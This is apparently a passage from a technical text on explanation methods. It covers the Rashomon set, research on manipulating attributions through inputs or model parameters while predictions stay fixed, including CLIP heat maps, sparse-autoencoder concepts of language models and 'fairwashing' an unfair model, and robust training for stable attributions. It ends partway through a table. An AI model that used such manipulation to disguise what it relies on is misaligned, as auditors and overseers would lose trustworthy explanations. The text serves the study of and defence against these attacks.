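One end of a range is often enough to answer a question, even when the range is as wide as 1.0 to 8.6. In the COMPAS analysis, the highest reliance on race and sex was 1.56, and the lowest reliance on age, prior offences and charge was 1.77. Every good model therefore relies more on the second group, although both ranges are wide. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, between 1.62 and 1.73, so this conclusion is less certain for the wider population of defendants.

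When correlated features make the range wide, it helps to treat them as a group. Shuffling salary and deposits together in the regression with θ = 0.04 gives a range of 7.9 to 9.4. All the good models rely heavily on the pair and differ only in how they divide the weight between the two features. Reporting both ranges would give a reader more information than either a single model's attribution or the wide range for salary alone.

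A smaller θ also narrows the range, but an analyst needs a reason to choose it, such as the harm a small loss in accuracy would cause. Adding a penalty to the definition of the set narrows the range too, but has the drawback seen in the ridge example.

Even wide intervals can miss the true reliance. Fisher and colleagues simulated data from a curved relationship and analysed them with linear models. Their intervals were typically two to four times as wide as those from a standard method. Under moderate curvature, their intervals contained the true reliance at the intended rate, while the standard method began to fail. Under strong curvature both methods failed, and larger samples generally made this worse by narrowing the intervals around the wrong answer.

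Whether RID is a better summary depends on the decision. A laboratory that can test only a few genes can reasonably start with those used by the largest share of good models. A court that wants to know whether an accurate model could avoid using a defendant's race needs the lower limit of the range, because an average over models would hide a rare model that avoids it. An auditor can use the full width of the range to judge how much freedom a developer had to choose a model because of its explanation.

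## How an explanation can be changed while predictions stay the same

Retraining changes explanations by accident, but someone can also change them deliberately. Input manipulation makes a small change to an input that alters the explanation while the prediction stays the same. The model does not change, so this does not involve a second model from the Rashomon set. Model manipulation changes a model's parameters so that its explanations differ while its accuracy stays about the same. The result is a different model, which is in the Rashomon set if its loss is within θ of the best.

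### A ripple and an unused input

The functions x and x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01. The first has a slope of 1 everywhere, but the slope of the second is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which varies between −9 and 11. If the right answer is always x, the sine term adds an average squared error of only about 0.00005. A Rashomon set with θ = 0.0001 therefore contains both functions, provided that the hypothesis space includes them both, which a space of straight lines does not.

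Replacing x with the rippled function is model manipulation, but the rippled function also allows input manipulation. Moving the input from x = 0 to x = 0.00314 changes the function's slope from 11 to −9 but raises its output by only 0.003. Accuracy limits the height of a bump in the output, but a low bump can still be steep if it is narrow.

The other example uses a linear model, without a ripple. Suppose that every case in the data has x₂ = 0, and the model is 3x₁ + wx₂. Its predictions on the data are the same whether w is 0, 50 or −50, but the input gradient for x₂ equals w. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between these models. A ridge penalty would, because even a very weak one sets w to zero, which does not reduce accuracy on the data.

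### Changing the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to an image that altered its explanation as much as possible. They limited how far each pixel could change and required the predicted class to stay the same. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a compact classifier. The attribution methods were the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. The explanations changed even though the classifier's confidence hardly did. In one example, the region marked as important moved from a truck to the cloud above it.

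Even random noise disturbed the explanations. When it changed each pixel by at most 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The deliberate changes had a much larger effect. Counting the pixels that stay in the top 1,000 exaggerates what a viewer would notice, because noise disturbed small pockets of the map without substantially changing its overall shape. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate. They average gradients along a path, which removes most of a ripple. For example, the average slope of the rippled function between x = 0 and x = 1 is 1.008.

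Ghorbani and his co-authors also tested influence functions, which explain a prediction by finding the training examples that affected it most. For 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after the manipulation.

They explain these results using second derivatives. When an input moves by a small δ, the model's gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so input manipulation cannot change its gradient. The second derivative of the rippled function reaches 10,000 in size, so moving x by 0.001 can change the slope by nearly 10.

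The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. For example, the model g(w·x) applies a curved function g to a weighted sum of the inputs. If the weights are equal and their squares add up to 1, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by 10ε with 100 weights of 0.1, and by 100ε with 10,000 weights of 0.01. The relative change in the gradient grows in the same proportion. But in this model the gradients of all the inputs change by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Changing the ranking requires a network with at least two such units.

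### The curvature argument

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a small change to an image can bring its explanation close to a target chosen in advance while keeping all the network's outputs nearly constant. They tested six explanation methods, with 100 images each, on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. The new explanations closely resembled their targets, which came from unrelated images. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

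Their theory starts from the surface on which the network's output is constant. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so its direction turns as the surface bends. For example, if the output is x² + y², the lines of constant output are circles. A step of 0.01 along the circle turns the gradient by about half a degree if the radius is 1, and by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.01.

For networks with smooth activation functions, Dombrowski and his co-authors prove that

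change in the gradient's direction ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface.

Two inputs can be close in a straight line but much farther apart along the surface, like houses on opposite banks of an inlet. Two nearly identical images can therefore have very different gradients even when the curvature is moderate. Networks of rectified linear units have surfaces made of flat pieces that meet at sharp kinks, where the curvature is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

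The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it proves that low curvature keeps gradients stable over short distances, but not that high curvature makes a small manipulation possible. The evidence that small manipulations exist comes from the experiments. The theorem also covers only the gradient, although smoothing the network's activation functions made all six explanation methods harder to manipulate.

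### Input manipulation on newer models

These experiments used image classifiers that are now old. In the workshop paper *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) tested three versions of CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The explanations were heat maps showing how closely each patch of an image matches a given text. Babadi and Karimipour altered images to move the highlighted area without changing the model's overall prediction.

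No class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average. To measure how much the heat maps changed, Babadi and Karimipour divided the area highlighted both before and after the manipulation by the area highlighted at either time, so a ratio of 1 means no change. The ratio was 0.45–0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56–0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73–0.87 on Flickr30k. If the two highlighted areas are the same size, they share about 62% of their patches at a ratio of 0.45 and about 93% at 0.87. The manipulation therefore moved a substantial part of the explanation on ImageNet but little of it on Flickr30k.

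CLIP's prediction depends on one summary of the whole image, whereas the heat map uses separate summaries of the patches, so the two can change somewhat independently.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested explanations produced by sparse autoencoders, which convert a language model's internal activations into a list of concepts, of which only a few are active at a time. They used Gemma 2, with two or nine billion parameters, and Llama 3, with eight billion. They replaced or added a single token in each text and measured how much the active concepts changed. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between the text's concepts and those of an unrelated text. The manipulations worked in most of the scenarios they tried, without notably affecting the language model's own activations.

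Li and colleagues assume that texts which differ by one token have similar meanings, which is reasonable on average but not for every replacement. One token can be a large change in a text of ten or 20 tokens, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case its concepts should change too. The stability of the model's activations is better evidence, because they are the autoencoder's only input. If the activations barely change while the list of concepts changes a lot, the autoencoder is the sensitive component, whereas in the experiments on gradients it is the classifier.

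### Changing the model

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, left the images alone and changed the network. They continued training three image classifiers to minimise

classification loss + λ × distance from the desired kind of explanation.

This has the same form as Ross's penalty on input gradients. Ross wanted to stop the network from using certain features, whereas Heo and colleagues wanted to change its explanations without any loss of accuracy.

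The researchers used two main explanation methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score for a class backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarse heat map. The table gives the share of test images whose explanations changed by more than the threshold they set for each goal. The last two rows are averages over two classes, elephants and fire engines.

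| Goal | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight a fixed region | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Hide the most important pixels | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Move the centre of the map | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Swap the maps of two objects | LRP | 94.8% | 32.8% | 0% |
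| | Grad-CAM | 35.5% | 81.8% | 2.0% |

It was therefore easier to make explanations uninformative than to replace them with a specific false one, and on DenseNet121 the swap almost never worked. The changes held for images outside the training set, so one manipulated network gives altered explanations for new inputs, whereas input manipulation must be repeated for each image.

Accuracy on the ImageNet validation set fell by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points for VGG19, 0.2 to 3.1 for ResNet50 and 0.7 to 2.7 for DenseNet121. If we define the Rashomon set by validation error and measure the tolerance θ from the original network's error, a θ of one percentage point would exclude most of these models, and 3.1 points would include them all.

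Changing one kind of explanation sometimes changed another. When the researchers trained ResNet50 to highlight a fixed region under LRP, its Grad-CAM maps also passed the threshold for 42.1% of images. When they trained it to do so under Grad-CAM, its LRP maps passed for only 0.8%. SmoothGrad, which relies on averaging, was much harder to change. Getting a visually convincing result on VGG19 lowered top-five accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses) by about ten percentage points.

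*Fairwashing* (2019) and later work warn that an organisation could exploit this kind of freedom to make an unfair model look fair.

### Directions the data do not constrain

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why model manipulation works by generalising the example in which x₂ is always zero. The part of the input space that realistic data occupy, called the data manifold, is usually small. For instance, most combinations of pixel values look like static. Training determines how the output changes along the manifold but not in directions that leave it.

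Suppose the manifold has d dimensions and the full space has D. By the theorem, for any classifier with bounded gradients and any target explanation, there is another classifier that has the same output at every point on the manifold and a gradient that matches the target to within a mean squared error of d/D. The outputs on the manifold fix the gradient in the d directions along it. With the scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each of these directions contributes a squared error of at most 1. The gradient in the other D − d directions can match the target exactly, so the average error over all D directions is at most d/D.

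For an image of 784 pixels and a manifold of 14 dimensions, the limit is 0.018. This is small compared with a target that has large scores all over the image. But if the target has a score of 0.5 at 1% of the pixels and zero elsewhere, a blank map has an error of 0.0025. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a recognisable copy of every target.

It also doesn't guarantee that the new classifier belongs to a given Rashomon set, because the classifier is some smooth function that a hypothesis space of small trees or fixed-size networks may not contain. The experiments address this gap. Anders and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 to give explanations shaped like the number 42. The explanations had a structural similarity to the target of around 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. They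 manipulated explanations from LRP and three gradient-based methods, and a single manipulated network was enough for all three gradient-based methods.

The team also estimated the data manifold, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and removed the part of each explanation that pointed off it. The remaining parts were similar for the original and manipulated networks, which supports the team's account that explanations can be changed through directions off the manifold. Removing the off-manifold part would not remove the ripple in x + 0.01 sin(1000x), because the ripple runs along the data. Two models that agree exactly on the manifold must have the same gradients along it, but models that agree only approximately can have different ones.

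A credit model adapted from Anders and colleagues shows how off-manifold freedom affects tabular data. Tax is always 40% of income, so adding 10 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score adds zero for every real applicant. If the original weights were 0.1 for income and 0 for tax, the new ones are 4.1 and −10. For an applicant with an income of 1, multiplying each weight by its input gives contributions of 4.1 from income and −4 from tax. Both look important, but treating them as a group, as with salary and deposits, would show that together they still add only 0.1.

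### Scores that cancel out, and shifted inputs

Some changes to a model's explanations leave its output the same for every input, realistic or not. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 102 and 101.

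*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that we can therefore add the same function of the input to every raw score without changing any probability. This can change the gradients of the raw scores arbitrarily, and many explanation methods use those gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives an example with Grad-CAM. After such a change, the map based on raw scores highlighted the wrong place in a picture containing a soccer ball, while the map based on probabilities stayed the same.

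Changing how the inputs are coded can also change an explanation without changing the predictions. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for MNIST, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The networks have identical outputs and gradients for corresponding images, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives different attributions. For example, the model 3x gives an input of 1 a contribution of 3. If we subtract 1 from every input and use the model 3x + 3 instead, the same case has an input of 0 and a contribution of 0. Integrated gradients also differed between the networks when the baseline was zero, but not when it was a black image in both.

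### Images that activate a neuron

Feature visualisation explains part of a network by showing the images that activate it most strongly. These can be real images from a data set or synthetic images optimised to activate that part. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024) continued training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to change which real images most strongly activated each channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions). The loss also included a term that kept the network's outputs close to the original ones.

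In the last convolutional layer, images with different subjects replaced most of the original top images. Accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 56.5% after ordinary further training. In a variant that promoted pictures of goldfish, goldfish dominated the top images of many channels, and accuracy was 56.3%. Early layers, which detect edges and colours, were harder to change. The researchers found little sign that the old behaviour had moved to another channel.

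The top images are a small part of what a channel responds to. The average rank correlation between a channel's activations before and after the main manipulation was 0.53, so about three quarters of image pairs kept the same order, ignoring ties. Someone who looked only at the top images would conclude that the channel had a completely new role.

The synthetic images hardly changed. One channel's synthetic image still suggested cats even when most of its top real images were goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues caution that they had not tried to manipulate the synthetic images, so this does not show that synthetic images are more robust. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports that synthetic images can be manipulated. In a ResNet-50 with a test accuracy of 75.1%, the synthetic images for the "wolf spider" neuron became more like a picture of a Dalmatian.

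### When a changed explanation is correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) sets out the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this assumption holds, a method that gives different interpretations of two models with the same decisions would be unfaithful, and the explanations in these experiments would have been wrong.

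The assumption fails for models that agree only on the available data, such as the earlier pair of lending models that used income and length of employment. A method that gave both models the same attributions would be wrong about at least one of them.

Input manipulation doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong either. The rippled function does have a slope of 11 at one point and −9 at another. Ghorbani and his co-authors likewise say of their own results that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that the fragility is a property of the network. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the gradient at one image as a measure of the network's sensitivity at nearby images.

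Whether a large score for the unused input x₂ is correct depends on what the score is meant to measure. If w is 50, a gradient of 50 correctly describes how the output would change if x₂ rose slightly. But x₂ is zero in every case, so it contributes nothing to any prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language systems that give reasons for their outputs, defines faithfulness as how far the stated reasons influenced the prediction. By that standard, a large score for x₂ is misleading.

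If two models give the same output for every input, a difference between their attributions cannot reflect a difference in input-output behaviour. It may come from the raw scores or the choice of baseline, as in the softmax and MNIST examples. Explanations of the models' internal workings can differ and both be accurate, because two networks can compute the same function by different steps. Srinivas notes in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that an invertible transformation can make a network's internal features unintelligible without changing what the network does. For instance, a layer in one network could pass on two features, while the same layer in another passes on their sum and difference, from which the next layer recovers the originals.

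### What would show that an explanation is wrong

An explanation can be tested on the manipulated model. If a heat map correctly identifies which pixels matter, disrupting the highest-scoring pixels should affect the prediction more than disrupting random ones.

Heo and colleagues ran this test on 10,000 images with a DenseNet121 they had trained so that its Grad-CAM maps hid the most important pixels. They disrupted pixels in the original map's order, in the new map's order, and in random order. The original map's order was almost equally effective on the original and manipulated networks, while the new map's order was less effective than random on both. So the manipulated network still relied on much the same pixels as the original, and its new explanation was wrong.

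If the new order had instead worked on the manipulated network and the old order had not, the network would have changed what it relied on, and the new map would have been correct. Ross's penalty produced this kind of change on Decoy MNIST, where the network stopped relying on the grey squares. Similar objectives can therefore change either what a network uses or only what its explanation shows, and we cannot tell which from the explanation alone.

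Heo's test covers one network and one kind of manipulation, so it doesn't show that all the other altered maps were wrong. Disrupting pixels also creates unrealistic images, and a model manipulated off the data manifold may behave strangely on those inputs.

In the credit data, nobody's income rises without their tax rising too. Raising an applicant's income by 1 and her tax by 0.4 raises the manipulated model's score by only 0.1, the same as in the original model. Raising her income alone by 1 raises the manipulated model's score by 4.1, which makes income look very important. If the explanation is supposed to tell applicants how a higher income would affect their score, the right test is to change both, and the weight of 4.1 overstates the effect.

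## What robust training does to explanations

Explanations are easiest to manipulate where a network's gradient changes sharply over a short distance, or where the data barely constrain the gradient. Robust training constrains it further by penalising models that respond strongly to small changes in their inputs. The resulting explanations are usually more stable and often look clearer to people, but they are not necessarily more faithful.

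### Three training objectives

Adversarial training chooses the parameters w that minimise

the average over cases of max L(w, x + δ, y),

where L is the loss, y is the right answer, and the maximum covers every perturbation δ whose length is at most r. In practice, an attack searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at that point. The objective restricts the loss in a whole neighbourhood of each training case.

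An input-gradient penalty leaves the training cases as they are and minimises

average loss + λ × average squared length of the input gradient.

It restricts how steep the model is at the training cases. A curvature penalty minimises

average loss + λ × average size of H,

where H is again the matrix of second derivatives. It restricts how fast the gradient changes.

These objectives have very different effects on two models from the discussion of manipulation. The first model is 3x₁ + 50x₂, where x₂ is zero in all the data and the right answer is 3x₁. With r = 0.1, an attack can change x₂ enough to move the output by 5, which gives a squared error of 25. Without the weight of 50, the worst squared error is 0.09. Adversarial training and a penalty on the gradient of the output therefore both remove the weight. A curvature penalty has no effect, because a linear model has no curvature.

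The second model is the rippled function x + 0.01 sin(1000x), where the right answer is x. The worst squared error within a distance of 0.1 is at most 0.0121, compared with 0.01 for x alone, so adversarial training hardly discourages the ripple. The gradient penalty does discourage it, because the average squared slope is 51 instead of 1. The curvature penalty discourages it more strongly, because the second derivative reaches 10,000 instead of zero.

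Which model adversarial training favours also depends on the shape of the permitted perturbations. In a linear model, a perturbation of length r can change the output by up to r times the length of the weight vector, so adversarial training, like ridge, favours weights of (1, 1) on salary and deposits over (2, 0). If the attack can instead change each feature by up to r, it can change the output by up to r(|w₁| + |w₂|), which is the same for both models, so adversarial training, like the lasso, favours neither.

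Researchers also differ over which gradient to penalise. Some penalise the gradient of the loss, which for squared error is zero wherever the model fits exactly. That penalty would be zero despite the weight of 50 on x₂, because the model makes no errors on the data.

All three objectives leave the network's architecture, and therefore its hypothesis space, unchanged. They select a different model from that space, and that model is in the Rashomon set only if its ordinary loss is within θ of the best.

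### Why smoothness limits disagreement between gradients

Suppose two functions on the real line never differ by more than ε, and the second derivative of their difference never exceeds K in size. Their slopes then differ by at most

√(2εK),

a result known as the Landau–Hadamard inequality. The proof is short. Let s be the gap between the slopes at some point. This gap can change at a rate of at most K, so between a distance h to the left of the point and a distance h to the right, the difference between the functions must change by at least 2sh − Kh². It can't change by more than 2ε, because it stays between −ε and ε. Setting h = s/K gives s²/K ≤ 2ε, which rearranges to the bound.

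With ε = 0.01 and K = 10,000, the slopes can differ by up to 14.1. The ripple has these values of ε and K, and its slope differs from that of x by up to 10. With the same ε but K = 1, the slopes can differ by at most 0.14. Two smooth models that make nearly the same predictions must therefore have nearly the same gradients. With many inputs, the same bound applies along every straight line through a point.

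The functions must agree everywhere nearby, not just at the data points. The functions x and x + 0.1 sin(πx) are equal at every whole number, and the second derivative of their difference stays below 1. If all the data were at whole numbers, both would fit perfectly, yet their slopes differ by up to 0.31. Srinivas also writes that two models can agree on infinitely many predictions and still have very different gradients.

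Smoothness does make slopes agree more closely if the data are dense. When two functions agree exactly at points a distance Δ apart, their slopes between those points differ by at most KΔ/2. With K = 1, this limit is 0.5 for a spacing of 1 and 0.05 for 0.1. But covering 30 features with ten values each would take 10³⁰ cases, and real data often lie on a manifold that doesn't extend in some directions. A curvature penalty can't determine the gradient in those directions, as the weight on x₂ showed. Adversarial training and gradient penalties can determine it, but only by favouring a small response where the data don't require a large one.

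### Gradient penalties and transferred attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether smoother gradients would make a network both easier to interpret and harder to fool. They suspected that noisy gradient maps came from a problem in the network itself. Methods such as SmoothGrad average out the noise, but attackers use the raw gradient, so a smoothed map may hide pixels that the network is sensitive to.

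They penalised the gradient of the loss, an idea that dates back to 1992. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters. They chose the λ that gave the best robustness while keeping at least 97% of normal validation accuracy. The main attack changed every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raised the loss.

The penalised networks resisted attacks designed for other networks better than any alternative when the changes to the images were large. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for changes up to 0.3, the size used in that training. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks designed for them, and those altered images also fooled every other network. On house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training protected best against attacks on the network itself.

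Defensive distillation, one of the comparison methods, shows why a small gradient is weak evidence of robustness. On two of the data sets, its gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so the attack left the images unchanged. But the distilled networks still misclassified images that had been altered to attack other networks.

When an attack succeeded against a penalised network, the altered digit often looked like the digit the network predicted. In a pilot study by Ross and Doshi-Velez, 11 people rated such mistakes as more legitimate. This suggested that an attack on a robust network could show a person what the network responds to.

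### The penalty of Woods, Chen and Teuscher

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) turned this observation into a method of explanation in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. The method needs a very robust network, so much of their work is about training one.

Their penalty takes its inspiration from Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much a function can change over a given distance. A true Lipschitz constraint permits any slope up to a maximum. Woods and colleagues instead push all slopes towards zero. For each training image, they pick one of the network's raw class scores at random and add

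ψ × the average over pixels of (rate of change of that score with the pixel)²

to the loss, where ψ sets the strength. Penalising all 1,000 class scores of an ImageNet classifier would take 1,000 extra gradient calculations per image. Tests on CIFAR-10 with up to eight scores at a time gave almost the same results as one.

The penalty acts only at the training images, and a network of rectified linear units can have a zero gradient there while its output changes sharply just beside them. Woods and colleagues therefore tried combining the penalty with random noise or adversarial training. They replaced the rectified linear units with a smooth version, because training with the penalty optimises the units' slopes, and this calls for slopes that change without jumps. They also pushed the raw scores towards zero, which removes the freedom to shift every score equally without changing the probabilities.

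To compare networks, they plot accuracy against the size of the attack. They measure size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, where 1 is the change from an all-black to an all-white image. The accuracy-robustness area is the area between a network's curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. If accuracy falls in a roughly straight line, this area is about

½ × (clean accuracy − naive accuracy) × attack size at which the network does no better than naive.

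Here "clean" means measured on unaltered images. The main CIFAR-10 results are:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy-robustness area |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 0.0013 |
| Penalty, ψ = 4 | 92.4% | 0.0039 |
| Penalty, ψ = 30 | 90.2% | 0.0059 |
| Penalty, ψ = 220 | 84.5% | 0.0083 |
| Penalty, ψ = 12,000 | 56.5% | 0.0110 |
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 0.0107 |
| Adversarial training, larger network | 90.9% | 0.0124 |
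| Penalty, adversarial training and other changes | 68.4% | 0.0197 |

The main comparison is between the last two rows. The network with 68.4% accuracy loses all predictive power at an attack size of about 0.07, so the formula gives ½ × 0.584 × 0.07 = 0.0204, close to the measured 0.0197. The network with 90.9% accuracy loses it at about 0.03, and the formula gives 0.0121, close to the measured 0.0124. The first network is more accurate than the second once the attack size exceeds 0.013, and people generally can't see an attack of that size.

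This comparison doesn't isolate the penalty. The 90.9% network was a slightly larger model whose results came from another research group by personal communication, and the 68.4% network also used adversarial training. Woods and colleagues' own network with adversarial training alone had higher accuracy and a larger area than the network with ψ = 220. The smooth units and other refinements improved on the plain penalty, but combining all the methods produced the largest area.

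The weak penalty is more relevant to the Rashomon set. At ψ = 4, the area tripled and clean accuracy did not fall, so if we measure fit by test error, this network belongs to the same set as the standard one even at a small tolerance. Including the 68.4% network would require a tolerance of about 24 percentage points.

On ImageNet, their best network had an area of 0.0053, which was 2.4 times the best earlier result they could calculate.

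### Adversarial explanations

An adversarial explanation starts with an image and a class, which need not be the one the network predicted. An algorithm changes the image to raise the network's score for that class as far as it can within a limit on the size of the change. The viewer sees the original, the altered image and the difference between them. In one example, Woods and colleagues started with an image of a sandwich. Raising the score for "donut" put a hole where the bun had a wrinkle, and raising the score for "horse" added legs and something like a saddle.

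An adversarial explanation alters an image to change the model's prediction and shows the viewer the altered image as the explanation. Input manipulation uses similar optimisation to change the explanation while keeping the prediction fixed, and it succeeds when the viewer doesn't notice the alteration.

The method fails on a standard network because the added pattern looks like static. Adversarial training alone produced some recognisable features, but the changes for "car" and "cat" looked much alike. Networks trained with the penalty produced clear, distinct features, with or without adversarial training, but only when the penalty was strong. At ψ = 220, many of the changes made by ordinary attacks still looked like noise, while at ψ = 12,000 they looked like deliberate changes to the object. The networks with the clearest features were therefore also among the least accurate.

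Woods and colleagues compared their adversarial explanations with Grad-CAM on the 68.4% network. For a picture of a cat, the Grad-CAM heat maps for "cat" and "truck" were mostly the same, although the classes have little in common. The adversarial explanation for "truck" added a truck to the picture. The one for "cat" darkened the animal's body and almost erased its face. Woods and colleagues infer that the face had counted against the correct answer.

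An adversarial explanation has a clear advantage over a heat map, because anyone can check its predicted class probabilities by running the network on the altered image. Its interpretation is less certain. The algorithm darkened the body and erased the face together, so we can't tell from the image how much the face mattered by itself. The evidence that the method explains the network's predictions is also limited to example images with the researchers' own commentary.

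The chest X-ray example is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than Woods and colleagues suggest, because the easiest way to change a prediction may not involve whatever produced it. They conclude that the heat map is unreliable because the pixels that an attack changed did not overlap with the region Grad-CAM highlighted. But in the model 3x₁ + 50x₂, an attack would change x₂ because it has the larger coefficient, even if x₂ is zero and contributes nothing to the output. Likewise, the legs added to the sandwich show what the network associates with horses, not why it predicted "sandwich".

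### Training for stable attributions

Most earlier work tried to improve noisy and unstable explanations by changing the attribution method, as Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) note in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. Changing the training is an alternative, but training for robust predictions does not guarantee robust explanations. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2021) shows that attacks can still alter the attributions of adversarially robust networks. One possible reason is that the ripple hardly affects the worst-case loss but changes the gradient completely.

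*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) therefore tries to limit how fast the gradient changes. Its method, Smooth Surface Regularization, penalises the largest eigenvalue of H, which measures curvature in the direction where the gradient changes fastest. The paper reports that this takes less computation than adversarial training and works with rectified linear units. For networks that are already trained, it also proposes averaging gradients over nearby inputs. It compares two kinds of averaging, and neither was best on every measure of similarity.

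A penalty that mainly shrinks a model's gradients can appear to stabilise its explanations even if they change as much as ever. Dividing all of a model's outputs by ten also divides its gradients by ten, so the distance between the attributions of two images falls to a tenth. Software usually rescales an attribution before displaying it, so the viewer would see the same maps. In *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier methods for ignoring this rescaling.

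### Stable rankings

People often look only at the few most important features. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, a 2024 conference paper, Chen, Guo and colleagues train networks to keep those features at the top. For two features i and j, let the gap be the difference between their attributions. The order of the two can't change under any perturbation shorter than

gap ÷ the largest rate at which the gap can change nearby.

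If the gap is 0.2 and it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the order stays the same within a distance of 0.1. Widening the gaps or reducing the curvature therefore helps protect a ranking. The R2ET method does both by rewarding gaps between the top k features and the rest, and penalising H.

They tested it on eight data sets. The table gives the average percentage of the top features that stayed at the top when an attack tried to displace them.

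| Training | Adult (income) | Bank | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.6 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| Curvature penalty only | 87.1 | 78.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 |
| Wider gaps only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 |
| Both (R2ET) | 92.1 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 75.0 |

Smooth Surface Regularization, which penalises curvature, helped on images. On tabular data, it did better than standard training on Adult but worse on Bank and COMPAS. In one analysis of COMPAS, the number of steps an attack needed had a correlation of 0.89 with the average gap around a case, but only 0.06 with the size of H. Even in a smooth model, the feature ranking is unstable when two features are nearly tied.

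These comparisons suit the Rashomon question because the models performed almost equally well. Chen and colleagues report only models whose AUC (the probability of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one) was within about 0.02 of the standard model's, with one marked exception. Models of similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how stable their explanations are.

Another comparison method, called adversarial training, often did poorly, keeping 56.0% of the top features on MNIST. But it trains on inputs altered to disturb the ranking of features, whereas adversarial training usually uses inputs altered to maximise the loss, so the result is little evidence about the usual method.

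At each step, R2ET protects the feature ranking from the step before without checking which features ought to be at the top, so it can entrench an order that arose by chance. Suppose that in the salary and deposits regression we reward the gap between the two weights at a rate of 0.04 per unit. If salary happens to be slightly ahead, the reward moves the weights from about (1, 1) to (2, 0), and if deposits are ahead, it moves them to (0, 2). The error rises by only 0.04, and the two possible models have clear but opposite rankings. Stability measures compare a model with itself at nearby inputs, so they can't detect this disagreement between models.

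### The learning rate as a regulariser

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (ICML 2026), Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour get more stable gradients by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, without adding anything to the loss.

Gradient descent with a high learning rate can't settle in a narrow minimum. If the loss near a minimum is ½aw², each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − ηa|. The distance shrinks only if the curvature a is below 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and 20 for 0.1. This limits curvature with respect to the parameters, whereas attributions depend on curvature with respect to the inputs. The two are related because the first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so a small change in an input often has the same effect as a small change in a weight.

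Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, a higher learning rate lowers the expected limit on input curvature. They assume, for example, that training is close to convergence and that a certain ratio between the sizes of signals and weights does not fall as the learning rate rises.

They tested the idea on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Sensitivity measures the most an attack can change the gradient's direction, with a deduction if the predictions also change. A sensitivity of 0.61 means the gradient turned by at least 36 degrees, and 0.10 means it turned by at least 6 degrees.

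| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
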